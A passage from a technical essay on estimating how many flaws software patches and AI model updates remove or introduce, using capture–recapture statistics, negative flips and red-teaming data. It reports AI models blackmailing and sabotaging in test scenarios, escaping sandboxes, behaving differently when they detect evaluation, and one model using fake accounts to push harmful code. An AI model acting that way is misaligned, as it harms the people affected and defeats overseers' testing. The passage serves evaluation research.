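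Deletions are harder to account for. Beale identified 21 security fixes that removed whole drivers or file systems, the largest of which deleted 168,000 lines. The record of such a fix lists the known flaw that prompted it. If the code also contained one undiscovered flaw per 10,000 lines, the largest deletion removed about 17 more. Nobody will ever trace those flaws to their origins, so a count of introduced flaws that relies on tracing will omit them.

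### The dispute over AI-written patches

The rate of faulty fixes may change as AI writes more fixes. In the third quarter of 2026, developers declared some AI involvement in 30% of fixes to older kernel code, and Beale considers this a minimum. The share of such fixes with a recorded test fell from 12% in mid-2025 to 7% in mid-2026.

*Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the password-manager company 1Password, examines how well AI models patch difficult vulnerabilities. The researchers chose six recent vulnerabilities whose official fixes had to change several files, functions or code paths. ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each made 540 attempts at every vulnerability, with different prompts and opportunities to check their work. Both models then graded the patches. The researchers excluded 400 attempts in which a model seemed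 to have looked for the official fix, which left 6,080.

According to 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), 26.0% of the LLMs' patches fixed the vulnerability and did no other harm. Another 20.1% fixed it but wrongly changed how the program behaved, for example by rejecting valid inputs. The remaining 53.9% left the vulnerability in place, added a new one, or both. Clean fixes made up 31% of patches when the prompt contained only correct guidance and 15% when it contained wrong guidance about the cause or the repair.

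The security firm Trail of Bits published a reply in September. According to Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, the firm objected that some prompts told the models to apply the wrong fix or forbade testing, and that the models ran at default reasoning settings instead of the highest. It also reported that 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the exploit supplied with the task, but cautioned that blocking one exploit is not a full repair.

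The 86% and the 26% are compatible, because they measure different things:

| Figure | What it measures | What it says about births |
|---|---|---|
| 86% | The supplied exploit no longer works | Nothing, since the patch may have added a flaw elsewhere |
| 26.0% | A complete fix with no harmful side effects | These patches caused no births that the graders noticed |
| 20.1% | A complete fix that wrongly changed other behaviour | Births if the team counts all defects, but not if it counts only vulnerabilities |
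| 53.9% | An unresolved vulnerability, a new one, or both | Some births, mixed with failures that added nothing |

Based on these totals, between 20.1% and 74% of patches added a flaw, if a flaw means any defect. If only vulnerabilities count, the upper limit is 53.9%. The 1Password grading scheme has separate categories for patches that added a vulnerability, and these are a better measure of newly introduced vulnerabilities than the headline figures.

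There are other reasons not to use the percentages as a birth rate. The six vulnerabilities were unusually complex, both companies have since released stronger models, and a bad patch adds no flaws to a product if a reviewer rejects it. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* objects that the grader was wrong about a third of the time and that the study had no human baseline. Without a baseline, we can't tell whether people fixing the same vulnerabilities would have added fewer flaws. Hussain (2026) adds in *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* that the paper contains arithmetic errors and overlooks earlier research.

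Other tests support the distinction between stopping an exploit and removing a flaw. *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a Northwestern University study of 112 security bugs. The newest of three Claude models stopped the crash about 90% of the time, but its patches passed the tests that maintainers had written for the real fix only about 61% of the time. In one PHP bug, a typical bad patch returned an error for any unusual input, which prevented the crash but broke calls that PHP is supposed to accept. Telling the models how to build and test the code raised success on C and C++ bugs by 20 percentage points, so the objection about prompts and settings has some merit. Wheeler also cites PatchBench, a set of 213 tasks with stricter checks, on which the best system succeeded 59% of the time. None of these success rates distinguishes new flaws from old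 ones that survived.

### PROBE and the bugs nobody fixes

*PROBE*, a benchmark published in October 2026, tracks flaws that existed on one date and were fixed later. The researchers saved copies of 20 software projects as they stood on 1 January 2025, then examined what maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. An AI model extracted 4,763 candidate bugs from the fixes. The researchers traced the changed lines back to the saved copies, and an AI agent checked whether each bug had existed there. After they merged duplicates, 2,457 bugs remained.

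About 47% of the candidates failed the tracing or the check, because the bug was too new or developers had since added or moved the code. Newly introduced bugs were therefore probably a large part of what maintainers fixed, though some of the excluded bugs were old ones in moved code. A person who reviewed 100 of the final bugs found 12 that were invalid or wrongly described, dated or located. An AI reviewer rejected 17 of the same 100, only 6 of which the person had also rejected.

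To estimate how many more of the original bugs maintainers would fix later, the researchers modelled the timing of the fixes. They measured time in bug-fixing commits, so that a quiet month would not look like a shortage of bugs. Let F(x) be the chance that maintainers have fixed a bug by time x, f(x) the corresponding density, and T the end of the 18 months. A bug appears in the data only if maintainers fixed it before T, so the model uses

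f(x) / F(T)

which is the density of a fix at time x, given that it came before T. This corrects for truncation. If k bugs appear in the data, the estimated total is k/F(T).

For example, a project might fix 100 old bugs in the first half of the period and 80 in the second. If the rate keeps falling by a fifth every half-period, F(T) is 1 − 0.8², or 0.36, and the total is 180/0.36 = 500. The removal formula gives the same answer, 100²/(100 − 80). But the data are equally consistent with maintainers fixing no more old bugs after T, in which case F(T) would be 1 and the total 180.

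The researchers fitted three curves to the 17 projects with enough bugs. They also tested each curve by fitting it to only the first half of the period and predicting the second half, when maintainers fixed 1,049 bugs.

| Curve | Predicted fixes in the second half | Fixed within 5 years | Fixed within 10 years | Fixed eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 928 | 5,195 | 7,197 | 13,030 |
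| Weibull | 957 | 5,326 | 7,471 | 15,089 |
| Lognormal | 1,008 | 5,884 | 9,389 | 747,859 |

The lognormal curve predicted best, but it implies an eventual total of one bug for every 1.5 lines of code. The five-year figures from the three curves agree fairly well, but only because all three assume that fixing continues at the same pace and that the rate declines smoothly.

The totals for single projects are doubtful even with the exponential curve, because the model gives every project the same chance of fixing a given bug with each bug-fixing commit. A project with few such commits therefore appears to have fixed only a small share of its bugs. The fitted rate implies that the template engine liquidjs, with 5,900 lines and 33 bug-fixing commits, began with about 880 bugs. It implies only about 550 for the PDF viewer pdf.js, which has 115,400 lines and 535 such commits.

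None of the curves can be used to count bugs that maintainers will never fix. Such a bug has no fix date, so it affects neither the shape of the curve nor k. A project with 500 bugs that will eventually be fixed would produce the same data whether it had no other bugs or 5,000 that will never be fixed. The researchers conclude that the number of observed bugs is a lower limit on the total and that the data provide no upper limit.

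Searches of the saved copies suggest that this invisible group is large. Ten runs of GPT-5.6 Luna produced 7,472 distinct findings, about three times the number of bugs in the maintainers' record. In samples from single runs of nine models, AI judges considered 85% of findings valid. The researchers estimate that, at maintainers' current pace, more than two-thirds of the valid bugs such agents report would go unfixed for at least ten years.

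## Estimating failures across retrained AI models

A software patch changes particular lines of code, and developers can usually name the behaviour they meant to alter. Retraining an AI model adjusts numerical weights on which nearly all of its behaviour depends, so one update can repair some failures and at the same time create others in areas that developers never meant to touch. Developers also can't trace these failures to a faulty line of code. If they have kept the old model, they can check whether a failure is new by running the same prompts on both versions, but only after someone has found the failure.

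Changing a model's safeguards can alter which failures users encounter, regardless of how retraining changes the model itself. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, explains that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model, but Fable has stricter safeguards. When these block a cybersecurity or biology request, a different Claude model answers instead. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. A team should therefore record each version's filters, standing instructions and fallback models as well as its weights.

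### What counts as one failure

The unit can be a single prompt, a cluster of similar prompts or a broad behaviour.

| Unit | Example | Problem for capture–recapture |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | One exact question that leads the model to invent a court case | People can ask the same thing in countless ways, so searchers rarely use the same prompt |
| Cluster of prompts | Requests for court cases on one obscure point of law | Reviewers must decide where one cluster ends and the next begins |
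| Broad behaviour | Inventing sources of any kind | Almost every search finds it, and few updates remove it completely |

Suppose a model invents cases in response to 1,000 different wordings of one request. If two searchers each find 10 of these wordings at random, they will have 0.1 in common on average, so they will usually record no overlap even though both found the same problem. If they count broad behaviours instead of wordings, both might find the same eight before and after an update that made each behaviour half as common. The estimate would be eight both times.

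Clusters are usually the best compromise. Clustering resembles the root-cause rule for code, but reviewers can rarely inspect the cause, so they have to group failures by the kind of request and the kind of error. They should set the cluster boundaries before they see the new model's results.

Outputs also vary between runs. Suppose each of 1,000 prompts makes a model fail 10% of the time. A team that runs each prompt once will see about 100 failures. If it repeats the test on the same model, it will again see about 100, but only about 10 prompts will have failed both times. The team would record about 90 repairs and 90 new failures even though the model had not changed.

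The team could reduce this problem by running each prompt ten times, recording a failure if at least five runs fail, and recording a repair only if at most one run of the new model fails. A prompt that fails 10% of the time would then enter the record only about 0.2% of the time, and one that fails half the time would falsely appear repaired about 1% of the time. However, this rule leaves out nearly all prompts that fail 10% of the time, and those failures would still affect one in ten users who sent them.

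*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) counts distinct, validated failures and reports how reliably they recur in independent trials. It also scores each failure's novelty by its distance from starting prompts and published attacks. Favouring novelty helps a search find new problems, but the search will rediscover fewer failures than an independent one would, which raises a capture–recapture estimate.

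The test procedure must also stay the same across versions. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a measured harm rate depends on how testers elicit harm, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling method, as well as on the AI model. If a team adopts a stricter scoring rule along with a new model, borderline answers that used to pass will look like new flaws.

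### What a fixed test set measures

Suppose a team runs the same 1,000 test cases on two versions of a model. The old version fails 200. The update fixes 120 of these and breaks 30 that used to pass.

| | New model passes | New model fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model passed | 770 | 30 | 800 |
| Old model failed | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Total | 890 | 110 | 1,000 |

Failures fall from 200 to 110. Of the 110, 80 are old failures that remain, so survival is 80/200 = 0.4, and the other 30, or 27%, are new. Researchers call these new failures negative flips, meaning cases that the old model handled correctly and the updated model gets wrong. The negative flip rate is 30/800 = 3.75% of the cases the old model handled correctly, or 30/1,000 = 3% of all cases. Publications use both definitions.

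The team doesn't need capture–recapture here, because it has tested every case on both versions. But the counts cover only those 1,000 cases. If the team drew the cases at random from real use, it could estimate that about 3% of all requests used to succeed but now fail, with a 95% interval of about 2.0% to 4.3%.

Most test sets are not random samples. A set made up of the old model's 200 known failures would show a fall to 80 but no new failures, because every case in it already fails. A set of cases that the old model passed would show new failures but no repairs. If the team collected cases because each had failed in a single run, many would pass the next time even without an update.

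A fixed test set can easily miss rare failures. If an update introduces a failure that affects one request in 10,000, a random set of 1,000 cases will contain no example of it about 90% of the time. Kaur calculates that if 520 independent prompts produce no harmful output, that result is 77% as likely with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 as with a rate of 1 in 2,000, so it barely distinguishes between them. For harm rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, 458 clean prompts are enough to shift the odds tenfold toward the lower rate. Fixed sets therefore work well for common failures, but for rare ones a team needs people or programs that actively search for them, and then an estimate of what that search missed.

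### Measured negative flips

The term "negative flip" comes from image recognition. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) reduced negative flips by training new image classifiers to match the old one, with extra weight on images that the old one had classified correctly. Xie and colleagues extended the idea to language processing in 2021. According to *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), their method limits the negative flip rate during training, and researchers now also use negative flips to measure the damage from preference alignment, which trains a model to give the kinds of answers people prefer.

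*Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes "robustness negative flips", in which an update makes a model vulnerable to attack on an input where the old model was robust. The new model may still handle the input correctly when nobody is attacking it, so an ordinary test can miss this loss of robustness.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, measured negative flips in five updates to openly available language models. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026. Each model answered 3,000 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark once, with no randomness. The table treats each wrong answer as a failure. The numbers of repaired failures are calculated from the published flips and rounded changes in accuracy, so they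 may be off by one or two.

| Update | Change in accuracy | Failures before | Repaired | Newly broken | Failures after | Share of failures that are new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | −0.6 points | 2,049 | 259 | 277 | 2,067 | 13% |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | +1.8 points | 2,174 | 288 | 234 | 2,120 | 11% |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | +2.1 points | 1,755 | 428 | 365 | 1,692 | 22% |
| Qwen 2 to 2.5 | +8.2 points | 2,001 | 520 | 274 | 1,755 | 16% |
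| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | +14.2 points | 2,120 | 643 | 217 | 1,694 | 13% |

The total for Llama rose by only 18, but 536 answers changed between right and wrong. In every update, roughly a quarter or more of the previously correct answers turned wrong, even in the Gemma update, which raised accuracy by 14 points.

Guessing may explain much of this turnover. A model that knew 723 of the 3,000 answers and chose at random among ten options for the rest would get about 951 right, as Llama 3 did. A successor that knew the same answers but guessed again on the rest would lose about 205 of those correct answers, compared with the 277 that Llama 3.1 lost. Sheng and Lu's results fit this explanation, since the old model had little confidence in most of the lost answers.

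Turnover also varied greatly between tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Qwen 3 failed only 31 (2.6%) of the 1,196 problems that Qwen 2.5 had solved. On the harder MATH benchmark, Mistral 0.3 failed 248 (55%) of the 449 problems its predecessor had solved, although overall accuracy rose by 1.8 points. A team therefore can't apply a survival or birth rate from one kind of task to another.

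Low confidence also predicted which answers would flip much less reliably on coding tests than on multiple-choice questions. In random pairs of one lost and one kept multiple-choice answer from MMLU-Pro, Sheng and Lu found that the old model had been less confident in the lost answer 74% to 84% of the time, depending on the update. On the two coding tests, the figure ranged from 44% to 70%, where chance would give 50%. A team therefore can't assume that only borderline behaviour will change.

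Developers can also influence the birth rate. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, describes a 2024 method that reduced negative flips by up to 40%. A developer who adopts such a method will introduce fewer new failures than earlier updates would suggest.

#### Repeating the questions

Cacioli also asked how many changes between versions are real rather than random variation between runs. He gave 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions to Llama 3 and 3.1 and to Qwen 2.5 and 3, ten times each. By his measure, performance changed reliably on 21% of the questions for Llama and 28% for Qwen. Qwen improved on 15.3% of questions and got worse on 12.7%, while its average accuracy rose by only 2.8 points.

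For the Llama models, he compared these results with a single run of each version. The single runs missed 179 (42%) of the 425 questions with a reliable change. They showed 329 changes, of which 83 (25%) were within the range he attributed to chance.

His threshold for a reliable change was low for borderline questions, because he calculated the typical error across all questions, including the many that a model always got right or always got wrong. In effect, a difference of two correct answers out of ten counted as reliable. If a model's chance of answering a question correctly stayed at 50%, two sets of ten runs would differ by at least two correct answers about half the time. But about 71% of the changes he counted as reliable for Llama, and 84% of those for Qwen, were shifts of at least four answers out of ten, so chance is unlikely to explain most of them.

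Cacioli also reports that Qwen got worse on 254 questions, a number within the range that shuffling the version labels could produce. The test appears to measure whether gains and losses are balanced, not whether the changes are real, so this result doesn't mean the losses were noise. Swapping the labels on a question turns a loss into a gain but doesn't alter the size of the change. If each of the 560 changed questions were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, losses would exceed about 299 only 5% of the time, and 299 is the limit he reports.

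#### Safety behaviour after a version change

Published safety results mostly compare overall rates instead of following individual cases. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was better than Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures. For example, it invented fewer facts and flattered users less. But it was slightly easier to manipulate with harmful system prompts (the standing instructions an operator gives a model), and its answers were needlessly discouraging or moralising slightly more often. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 likewise describes its standard safety evaluation results as mixed compared with Mythos 5.

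These comparisons show gains and losses in different areas, but not how many individual cases changed. If harmful answers fall from 50 to 30 in 1,000 cases, the update may have repaired 20 and broken none, or repaired all 50 and broken 30 others. The second possibility matters more to someone who has built safeguards around the old model's known failures.

### Narrow and general repairs

Developers often train a new model on failures reported in the old one. This can fix the reported cases but leave related ones unfixed, so known and unknown failures may persist at very different rates.

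*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes tests at Anthropic that placed models in fictional situations where they could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average. The researchers then trained it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well.

This reduced the rate only to 15%. When the example answers also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and it fell to about 1% with nearly three times as much training data. But Kutasov and colleagues report that training directly on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits.

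A team that used these test cases as its known failures would therefore get a misleading survival rate. The rate of misbehaviour on them fell from 22% to 3%, so the team would estimate that only about one in seven failures survived, but the separate audits showed no such improvement. The comparison is approximate because the researchers measured rates of misbehaviour and did not track individual failures.

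Other training had wider effects. The researchers wrote conversations in which the AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma, which is quite different from the tests, where the AI itself faced the dilemma. Training on 3 million tokens (pieces of text) of these conversations improved the test results as much as training on 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the model also did better on a broader assessment. In another experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories of AIs behaving well reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

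In these later experiments, the test scenarios give a fairer measure of survival because training had not included similar cases. But the result may not apply to a different model. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models could learn different values from identical alignment training, depending on which documents they had been trained on earlier.

#### Keeping some known failures out of training

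If known and unknown failures survive retraining at different rates, this mainly distorts the estimate of births, or new failures. Suppose a model has 1,000 failures, of which a team knows 200. Developers train on all 200, and 20 survive. Of the 800 unknown failures, 720 survive, and the update adds 50 new ones, so the new model has 790. If the team applied the known failures' 10% survival rate to all 1,000, it would expect only 100 to remain. It would then count the other 690 as births, when the true number is 50.

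The team could solve this by choosing half of the 200 known failures at random and keeping them out of training. If it treated all 200 as losses on capture, it would have no known failures left from which to estimate survival. Suppose that 10 of the 100 trained failures, 90 of the 100 held-out ones and 720 of the 800 undiscovered ones survive, and that retraining introduces 50 new failures. The new model then has 870 failures. The team can apply the held-out survival rate of 0.9 to the 900 failures it did not train on, which gives about 810 survivors. Adding the 10 trained failures that survived gives 820 old failures, so the estimate of births is 870 − 820 = 50. This assumes that the team has accurate estimates of the total number of failures in both versions, for instance from parallel searches of each.

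Withholding known failures from training makes the new model worse than it could be. The team could withhold them only in a trial run and then train the released model on all 200. However, a second training run may be expensive, and its survival rates may differ somewhat from those in the trial.

The team should hold out whole clusters instead of single prompts. If it trains on one wording of a request and holds out another, the training will probably affect both, and the held-out wording will no longer represent unknown failures. The team should also use new wordings when it retests. Suppose a cluster has 50 failing prompts, of which searchers reported 5, and training fixes those 5 but leaves 30 of the others failing. If the team retests only the reported prompts, it will record the cluster as gone, although most of it remains.

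### Fewer failures or less visible ones

As with software, a search finds p · N failures on average. Suppose testers found 100 failures in the old model and 40 in the new one. If the old model had 1,000 failures and p was 0.10, the following accounts of the new model all fit:

| Failures in the new model | Capture probability | Failures found | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.10 | 40 | Fewer failures, equally visible |
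| 1,000 | 0.04 | 40 | The same number, less visible |
| 2,000 | 0.02 | 40 | Twice as many, much less visible |

In ordinary software, p usually changes because people search differently. With an AI model, p can also change because the model detects that someone is testing it (which researchers call "evaluation awareness") and so behaves differently.

*Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 was less likely to break out of sandboxes, the isolated environments in which testers run it. But the model's evaluation awareness, its awareness of being tested, rose. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a review that used interpretability tools to examine the model's internal states during audits. The reviewers connected this awareness to a substantive choice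 by the model in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5.

As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much. We can infer very little about that from the 43% figure alone. Suppose a model misbehaved in 2% of audit transcripts. Without awareness, the rate could have been anywhere from 2%, if awareness had prevented no misbehaviour, to 45%, if it had prevented misbehaviour in all of the 43%. The rate could even have been below 2%, if the model sometimes misbehaved because it thought nothing real was at stake.

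During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get a real developer to accept harmful code, using fake accounts to add pressure. Newer Claude models behaved better in later tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being evaluated.

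Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic explaining why it withheld full results from a set of misbehaviour tests on Claude Haiku 4.5, which had also shown many signs of recognising the tests. According to Kutasov and colleagues, these were the only two released Claude models that Anthropic had trained on scenarios resembling its blackmail tests. This is a reason to doubt that a near-zero score on such a test means the failure is gone, though it does not prove that the training taught the models to recognise tests.

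#### Why a second search may not help

Two parallel searches can estimate p for failures that appear during testing, but they cannot account for failures that appear only outside it. The same problem arises when two teams share a tool that can detect only some flaws. If 600 of a model's 1,000 failures occur only when the model does not suspect a test, the estimate will be about 400, however many tests the teams run.

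The two searches therefore need different conditions as well as different searchers. One could use ordinary tests, and the other could use records of real use. If failures found in testing fell by 60% after an update but failures per million real conversations stayed the same, the update would more likely have made failures harder to find in testing than made them rarer. The team would need to review both sets of conversations in the same way and allow for changes in what users ask.

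#### When the searcher changes

Flaws can also become more visible when a better AI model searches for them. Pogorelec reports that when Anthropic tested Claude models on 1,829 published software vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of them and Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3%. A Mozilla engineer told Anthropic that each round of AI searches had left "fewer, subtler bugs" in Firefox, yet Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the discovery measures of Mythos 5.1.

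When developers use AI models to look for failures in other AI models, a better auditing model can make an improvement look smaller than it is. Suppose an old auditor found 100 failures in version 1, and a better one finds 90 in version 2. The number of failures seems to have fallen by only 10%. But if the new auditor finds 180 failures in version 1, the number it detects has fallen by half. Running the new auditor on the old model corrects for its greater skill, but not for a change in how well the audited model hides its failures.

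### The missing open-population study

No published study appears to have fitted an open-population model to failures across successive versions of an AI model. Studies of negative flips come close to measuring survival and births, but they test every case on both versions, so there is no capture probability to estimate, and they do not cover failures outside the test set. Red-teaming studies, in which people or programs try to provoke harmful behaviour, search beyond a fixed set, but they usually report how often attacks succeed or how many distinct failures they find, rather than capture histories across versions.

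A team could collect the missing data by running two independent searches of each version, grouping the failures it finds into clusters, and retesting every known cluster on each new model with fresh wordings. A failure that was absent from version 2 can reappear in version 3 even if nobody undid a repair, because the developer may have trained version 3 from a different starting point. The retests would therefore have to show when each failure was absent, as they would for a patch that someone undoes. The team would also need to keep the old models so that it could work out when each newly found failure first appeared.

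## Checking the assumptions and stating the result

The Jolly–Seber model allows for flaws being patched and introduced between rounds, but it still assumes that all flaws present in a round are equally easy to find, that finding a flaw doesn't change its chance of being found again, and that known and unknown flaws last equally long. All three assumptions often fail for software and AI models, and the failure of the first usually distorts the estimate most.

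### Flaws that are hard to find

Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws. A search finds each of 100 easy flaws with probability 0.5 and each of 900 hard ones with probability 0.02. On average it finds 50 easy and 18 hard flaws, or 68 in all. Two independent searches both find an average of 25 easy flaws and 0.36 hard ones, so the Lincoln–Petersen estimate is 68 × 68 / 25.36, or about 182, which is less than a fifth of the true total.

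The Jolly–Seber method does slightly worse. With three such rounds and no turnover, it estimates a stock of about 160 for round 2 and a survival rate of 88%. The survival rate should be 100%, but known hard flaws that nobody finds again look like removals. Pollock cites simulations that show the same pattern, with unequal capture causing serious underestimates of population size but much smaller errors in survival.

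Patching raises the share of flaws that are hard to find, because searchers mostly find the easy ones and developers then remove them. Suppose nobody adds any flaws, and the team patches everything the two searches found, runs two more searches on what is left, and keeps repeating this.

| Pair of searches | Easy flaws present | Hard flaws present | Found by each search | Found by both | Estimate |
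|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 900 | 68 | 25.4 | 182 |
| Second | 25 | 864 | 30 | 6.6 | 135 |
| Third | 6 | 830 | 20 | 1.9 | 205 |
| Fourth | 2 | 797 | 17 | 0.7 | 394 |

The true stock falls from 1,000 to 799, but the estimate nearly triples between the second pair and the fourth, rising by about 260. It rises because the remaining flaws are more alike, which reduces the formula's error. Developers patched about 90 flaws between those two pairs, so a manager who trusted the estimates would conclude that developers had also introduced about 350 new ones.

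Differences this large do occur. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) had five configurations of Claude models search ten small JavaScript projects for vulnerabilities, five times each. They compared the results with 44 findings from a rule-based scanner made by their employer, the security company Snyk. One configuration, Claude Opus 4.6 at medium effort, always found the command-injection and SQL-injection flaws the scanner had reported, but only 8% of the reported flaws involving missing resource limits and none of those involving forged cross-site requests.

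That configuration matched the same 25 of the scanner's findings in every run, which shows only that the model is consistent. Two of its runs would give an estimate of 25 × 25 / 25 = 25, although the list has at least 44.

Capture probability can also depend on how many flaws are present. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested language models on files with different numbers of planted vulnerabilities. In C code, Qwen2.5-72B found 91% of them when each file had one, 55% when each had three and 39% when each had nine. Patching could therefore make the remaining flaws easier for such a model to find. If 100 files had nine flaws each and developers patched all but three in each file, the model would find 347 flaws before patching and 164 after. A team that assumed the capture probability had stayed at its earlier value of 0.386 would estimate 426 remaining flaws instead of 300. Newer models may not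 have this weakness, but a team can test for it with planted flaws.

To check for unequal capture, the team can sort the flaws it finds by type and compare how often each type is found again. If the rates differ, the team can estimate each type separately. In the first example, this gives the right answer for the 100 easy flaws but usually gives no estimate for the hard ones, because two searches share no hard flaw about 70% of the time. Pollock quotes a rule of thumb that each round of an open-population study should include at least ten recaptures. To share ten hard flaws, each search would have to find about 10.5% of them, five times the rate in the example.

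### What mixture models can repair

A mixture model assumes that flaws belong to two or more groups with different capture probabilities, and estimates the size of each group. With two groups and equally thorough rounds, the model has four unknowns (the total, the share in one group and the two capture probabilities), so it needs at least four rounds.

Four rounds on the program with 1,000 flaws would find about 93 flaws once, 40 twice, 25 three times and 6 four times. A mixture model fitted to these counts can show that many flaws are hard to find, but it can't determine how many. Each row below includes the same 100 easy flaws.

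| Hard flaws | Chance of finding each | All flaws | Found once | Found twice | Found three times | Found four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 479 | 0.04 | 579 | 93 | 42 | 25 | 6 |
| 900 | 0.02 | 1,000 | 93 | 40 | 25 | 6 |
| 1,746 | 0.01 | 1,846 | 93 | 39 | 25 | 6 |

The rows differ only in the number found twice, which typically varies by about 6 through chance. All three totals are better than 182, but the record contains no good reason to prefer one.

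More data would separate these three because they all assume exactly two groups, but it would not help a team that doesn't know the shape of the distribution. In *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models*, Link (2004) constructed two populations for a six-round study. In one, capture probabilities are spread evenly between about 0.01 and 0.76. In the other, every animal has a probability of about 0.16, 0.45 or 0.69. Both produce exactly the same expected shares of animals caught once, twice and so on, but for every 100 animals caught, the first population has 22 uncaught and the second has 15.

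The gap can be much wider. Link also compared two common families of distributions, the logit-normal and the beta, over five rounds. The expected data differed by only about a tenth of a percentage point in any category, but for every 100 animals caught, one model implied 83 uncaught animals and the other 156. *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (Link, 2003) had already illustrated the problem for both open and closed populations.

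Data can support a lower bound even when they can't determine the total, as Mao (2008) showed in *On the Nonidentifiability of Population Sizes*. For the four-round example, the kind of bound used earlier for Echo's findings gives about 245 flaws. This is correct but weak, since the program has 1,000. A team that fits a mixture model should report the bound and the results of at least two different mixtures, not just the mixture that fits best.

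### When a find changes the chance of another

Trapping can make an animal avoid traps or, if it liked the bait, return to them. Ecologists call this trap response. Publishing a flaw can similarly change how often people report it. They will report it more often if tool makers add a test for it, but may avoid reporting it if a bounty programme pays only for first reports.

Let M be the number of known flaws present, p the chance of finding an unknown flaw and p′ the chance of finding a known one. Searchers then find p · (N − M) + p′ · M flaws, of which p′ · M are known. Putting these averages into N = M · n / m gives an estimate of

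M + (N − M) · p / p′

So the error affects only the estimated number of unknown flaws. In the earlier four-release example, version 2 had 400 known flaws and 600 unknown ones, with p at 0.5. If publicity raised p′ to 0.75, the estimated total would be 400 + 600 × 0.5/0.75 = 800 instead of 1,000. If searchers avoided known flaws and p′ fell to 0.25, the estimated total would be 1,600.

Nichols, Hines and Pollock studied this bias in *Effects of Permanent Trap Response in Capture Probability on Jolly-Seber Capture-Recapture Model* (1984). They simulated populations of 500 animals over ten samples. Each animal had an 80% chance of surviving between samples, and 100 new ones arrived each time to replace the average losses. An animal's first capture permanently changed its chance of being caught again. They ran each combination 1,000 times and averaged the error over the eight samples that have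 a population estimate.

| Chance of first capture | Error if recapture is 10 points more likely | Error if 10 points less likely | Error if 15 points less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −21.9% | +64.8% | +182.4% |
| 0.5 | −6.6% | +9.5% | +16.4% |
| 0.8 | −2.8% | +3.8% | +6.0% |

The errors are largest when capture is rare, because a 10-point change is then proportionally larger and more of the population is unmarked. Turnover also increases them. With a capture probability of 0.5 and a recapture probability 10 percentage points lower, the average error in a large-sample calculation was 6.6% when 90% of animals survived each interval and 23.7% when only 10% did. A software estimate is likewise most prone to this error just after a big rewrite, when few known flaws remain.

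Trap response did not bias the survival estimates, which use only marked animals, but it did make them less precise when animals avoided traps. The later study thus corrected Pollock, who had written in 1981 that trap response could also severely affect survival estimates.

Nichols and colleagues saw no obvious way to detect a permanent trap response from standard open-population data, because the usual tests compare marked animals only with one another. They suggested taking several samples within each period, as in the robust design, so that closed-population tests could detect it.

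A software team can also publish a random half of the known flaws and keep the details of the rest from searchers until the next round ends. Suppose version 2 has 200 published and 200 unpublished known flaws. Searchers of a frozen copy find 150 of the published ones, 100 of the unpublished ones and 300 new ones. The ordinary estimate is 400 × 550 / 250 = 880. But searchers found 75% of the published flaws and only 50% of the unpublished ones, which suggests that publication made flaws easier to find and the estimate too low. The team can correct this by setting the published flaws aside. This gives an estimate of 200 × 400 / 100 = 800 for the other flaws, and adding the 200 published ones brings the total to 1,000.

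### False births

Unequal survival does less harm to the stock estimate but, as in the retraining example, it can ruin the estimate of births. Suppose version 1 has 1,000 flaws, of which 400 are known. Half of the known flaws survive into version 2, compared with 95% of the unknown ones, and developers introduce 50 new flaws. Version 2 then has

200 + 570 + 50 = 820

The Jolly–Seber method applies the survival rate of 0.5 to all 1,000 flaws, so it estimates 500 survivors and 320 new flaws. Of those 320, 270 are old, unknown flaws miscounted as new.

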